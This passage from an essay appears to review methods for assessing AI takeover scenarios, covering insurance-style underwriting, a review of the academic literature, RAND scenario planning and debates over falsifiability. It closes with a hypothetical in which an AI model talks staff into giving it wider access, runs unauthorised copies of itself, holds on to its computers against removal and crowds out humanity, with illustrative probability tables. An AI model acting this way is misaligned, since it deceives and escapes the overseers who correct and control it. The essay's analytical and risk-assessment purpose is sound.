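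Separating the groups also lets the underwriters be sceptical and give an overblown story a frequency close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this could fail, because underwriters who are as anxious as the writers might push the total high enough that a regulator would ban the technology.

A good story in this method also contains a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, the AI company could notice the request for toxic molecules, and security agencies could check laboratories that hold the ingredients. Identifying these points is useful even if the underwriters' figures are poor.

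The frequency estimates are the least reliable part of the assessment. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers can calculate the damage from an imaginary bomb because they know what buildings and payrolls are worth. They mainly estimate losses, not the chance that a bomb will go off. For AI takeover, underwriters would have to guess how likely the event is, and they would get no feedback if they were wrong.

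Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Their model assumes that one disaster doesn't make another more likely, but a newly discovered weakness could lead to a string of attacks, and damage to a power grid could spread to banks and transport. Scenario writers may keep imagining events similar to those they already know. A misaligned AI might read the published stories and choose a method nobody had written about. Some stories would then have to stay secret, making them harder for experts to check.

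The method works poorly for extinction, which has no agreed price. An enormous price would outweigh every other risk in the total, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against letting a single horrific story determine policy in this way. The method seems better suited to the earlier stages of a takeover, such as the theft of a model or an attack on a power grid, because people would survive to measure the losses.

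### Questions drawn from 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the assumptions that make a scenario seem plausible before anyone quantifies it. In September 2024, they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on existential risk from AI and found 233 publications. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't focus on the subject, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers.

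Many of these papers define AI by comparing it with humans and measure its progress by its success at games and benchmarks. Many also connect loss of control with consciousness or sentience, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Many include calculated probabilities. Almost none discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment and political support.

Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into questions that a reader can ask of any scenario. The most useful ones are roughly these:

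- Does the argument infer general ability from success at games and benchmarks?
- Does the author move from AI to superintelligence, and what is supposed to connect them?
- Does the scenario need AI to be conscious?
- Does it present an uncertain future as something that anyone can calculate?
- Does it deal with infrastructure, ownership, regulation and politics?
- Does the author, or the author's employer, benefit from the attention?

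The question about infrastructure is probably the most valuable, because it reveals missing steps. If an AI acquires a million computers, someone has to make the chips and supply the electricity, and the AI's use of the computers has to go unnoticed. *AI 2027* does fairly well here because it covers chips, espionage, factories and government decisions. The question about consciousness is useful because an AI could take power without being conscious, so a story that relies on consciousness is needlessly harder to defend.

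If someone has something to gain from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, an AI company may gain from making its product sound powerful, and a critic from making a rival's fears sound silly.

The review also excludes books, blogs and reports that haven't gone through peer review, where most of the detailed takeover stories appeared. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss some views, including many critical ones. They still conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should treat as a priority. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because omitting chips and politics makes the papers' arguments incomplete but doesn't show that either would prevent a takeover.

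### Plausible and probable

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from RAND, recommends using AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. These planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation.

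A scenario is plausible if its steps fit together and nothing we know rules them out. A plausible scenario can still be very improbable, such as a particular lottery ticket winning. The students who read about Linda may have judged how well each description fitted her when they were asked how likely it was. Scenario planners avoid that confusion by asking openly about plausibility and using the answer only to decide what to prepare for.

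RAND recommends deciding in advance which observations should change a plan. For example, if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if AI automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios. RAND also wants forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how likely an event is if a particular policy is adopted. An official who hears only that the event has a 20% chance doesn't know whether the policy would lower it to 10% or leave it unchanged.

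This approach works best when one precaution helps in many scenarios. A reliable way to cut off a data centre would be useful against a rogue AI, a criminal gang or an ordinary software fault, so officials wouldn't need to work out which is most likely.

Preparing for a scenario without estimating its probability works less well when precautions compete for money or have serious drawbacks of their own. A careful writer can make almost any scenario sound plausible, and no government can prepare for all of them, so choosing among them requires at least a rough judgement of probability. The comparison with planning for a war over Taiwan is also imperfect. Military planners know the width of the strait and roughly how many ships each side has. Someone planning against an AI takeover has to guess the opponent's abilities, and the plan may fail if the guess is wrong.

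### Testing the links

Khlaaf's demand that scientific claims be open to disproof challenges all these methods, since none of them directly tests whether AI will kill everyone. The story Scripps News carried compares that prediction with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check that SpaceX doesn't have a working Mars vehicle, a lander or a base there. Critics can't check a prediction of extinction in a comparable way if it comes without a mechanism.

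Researchers can test links in a scenario even when they can't test its ending. Khlaaf does something like this with nuclear weapons. Nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, needed a USB drive to get in. A scenario in which an AI launches missiles over the internet therefore has a weak link today. Its writer could reply that the AI would trick an employee into carrying in the drive, and researchers could then study how facilities guard against that.

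In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might cause extinction by setting off a nuclear reaction in the whole atmosphere, which they could hardly test by experiment. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it couldn't. Ruling out that one step settled the question, because the disaster couldn't happen without it and the physics was well understood. An AI takeover also has necessary steps, but there is no comparable theory for the ones that concern an AI's goals.

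Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, replies to critics like Khlaaf by distinguishing two meanings of "unscientific". A claim may be impossible to test properly at present, as many forecasts about war with China are, or it may contradict known science, as a perpetual motion machine does. Masley accepts that warnings about extinction from AI are unscientific in the first sense, but argues that critics often treat this as if it showed that the warnings contradict known science.

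Masley also thinks the demand for falsifiability is too strict even for physics. Under Newton's first law, an object changes its velocity only if a force acts on it. If an experiment seemed to show otherwise, a physicist could always suppose there was a hidden force. This is a fair point about single experiments, but physicists didn't accept hidden causes without checking them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit but never found the planet, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

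Defenders of takeover scenarios can appeal to hidden causes in the same way, by suggesting that a model that seems harmless is concealing what it can do. That is reasonable if they also say how someone could find out, perhaps by training the model to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. Otherwise no result could count against their scenarios.

Soares's reply to questions about method, that an AI could devise strategies beyond human imagination, creates a similar difficulty. He may be right that a flaw in a particular story therefore wouldn't matter, but then the story's details can't support the conclusion either. A defender can't use a virus plot to make extinction believable and then dismiss the plot as irrelevant when a biologist finds a fault in it.

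A prediction can also be hard to test because of its wording. Homeland Security News Wire reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei raised the possibility of AI agents taking over much of the internet within six to 12 months, through a network of compromised computers under one controller. If this doesn't happen by September 2027, that won't prove Amodei wrong, because he said only that it was possible.

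A test result for a single link in a scenario applies only to the model tested, and a more capable model may behave differently. Some links, such as whether an AI would turn on people once it was strong enough to win, may be impossible to test safely.

### Seven questions and one scenario

These methods suggest a short list of questions for any takeover scenario:

1. What exactly is the outcome, and by when?
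2. What does the AI have to want?
3. Which steps have no substitute?
4. Which steps become more likely together?
5. Who has tested each step, on which AI, and against how much resistance?
6. What does the AI depend on, and who could cut it off?
7. What result would make the scenario less believable?

In a simple example, a company uses an AI model to help run its computers. The model persuades staff to give it wider access by saying this will speed up its work. It uses the access to run extra copies of itself, which earn money and acquire more computers. Within 20 years, machines run the mines, power stations and factories. They take so much land and energy that people can no longer survive, although nobody, including the AI, set out to kill them.

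The scenario ends in unintended extinction within 20 years, but it could stop much earlier, for example if the company discovered the copies and deleted them. Carlsmith also considers a standoff in which people can't remove an AI but still keep some of their power.

The scenario requires an AI that seeks more computing power than its assigned work needs and is willing to take it without permission. The AI must also care too little about people to leave them enough to live on. The theoretical arguments give a reason to expect some agents to be like this, but they don't show how often training produces such agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 searched for money, but that doesn't settle the question because its task required money.

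Persuasion makes the scenario vivid, but the AI could get access without it. In experiments, AI has persuaded people to do small, legal things, and giving a useful tool access may feel like one of them. If staff refused, the AI might break in, or the company might grant the access anyway to save money. However, the scenario does require the AI to keep its computers after people find out what it is doing, and it requires an economy that runs without human workers.

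Some invented numbers show how much each of these answers matters. The probabilities assume that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | First guess | After checking for substitutes and links |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wants extra computing power and would take it without permission | 20% | 20% |
| It gets the access it needs | 30% | 80% |
| It keeps and expands its computers when people try to stop it | 20% | 20% |
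| Machines come to run the economy without people | 30% | 70% |
| They leave people too little to survive | 50% | 50% |
| Whole scenario | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The first guess for access counts only persuasion. If breaking in also has a 30% chance and ordinary permission a 60% chance, and the three are independent, the AI has about an 80% chance of getting access by at least one route. The probability of the fourth step rises because an AI that has already defeated people's efforts to stop it is probably very capable, and so more likely to be able to run mines and factories. These two corrections raise the scenario's estimated probability about sixfold without any new evidence about AI. The scenario also now includes cases where the AI gets access without persuasion.

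The chance that the AI gets as far as keeping its computers against people's wishes is about 3%, nearly three times the chance of extinction. Someone who cares about loss of control should therefore give a different answer about the same scenario than someone who cares only about extinction.

New evidence could then change the verdict in either direction:

| Finding | Step it changes | Whole scenario |
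|---|---|---|
| AI can't persuade trained staff to grant access | Access falls from 80% to 72% | 1.0% |
| Models almost never seek resources beyond their task, even when they believe nobody is watching | Motive falls from 20% to 2% | 0.1% |
| Companies can reliably find and shut down unauthorised copies | Keeping computers falls from 20% to 2% | 0.1% |
| Models repeatedly regain access after realistic attempts to remove them | Keeping computers rises from 20% to 60% | 3.4% |
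| Powerful AIs reliably leave people enough to live on | Harm falls from 50% to 5% | 0.1% |

Different starting guesses would change all the totals, so these percentages shouldn't be quoted as forecasts. But persuasion would still have a small effect under different guesses, as long as the AI has other good ways to get access. If a company kept the model off its important systems and protected them well against intrusion, persuasion might become the only way to get access, and the same experiment would matter a great deal.

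The AI's dependence on human technicians could also change the conclusion, but only until robots took over the repairs, so an assessment made today might be out of date within a few years.

A company that distrusts every number in these tables could still use them to decide what to test next. It could give a model broad access to a copy of the company's network, then see whether the security team can find every unauthorised process and shut the model out. For this scenario, that test would be more informative than another experiment on whether the model can persuade someone to grant it access.
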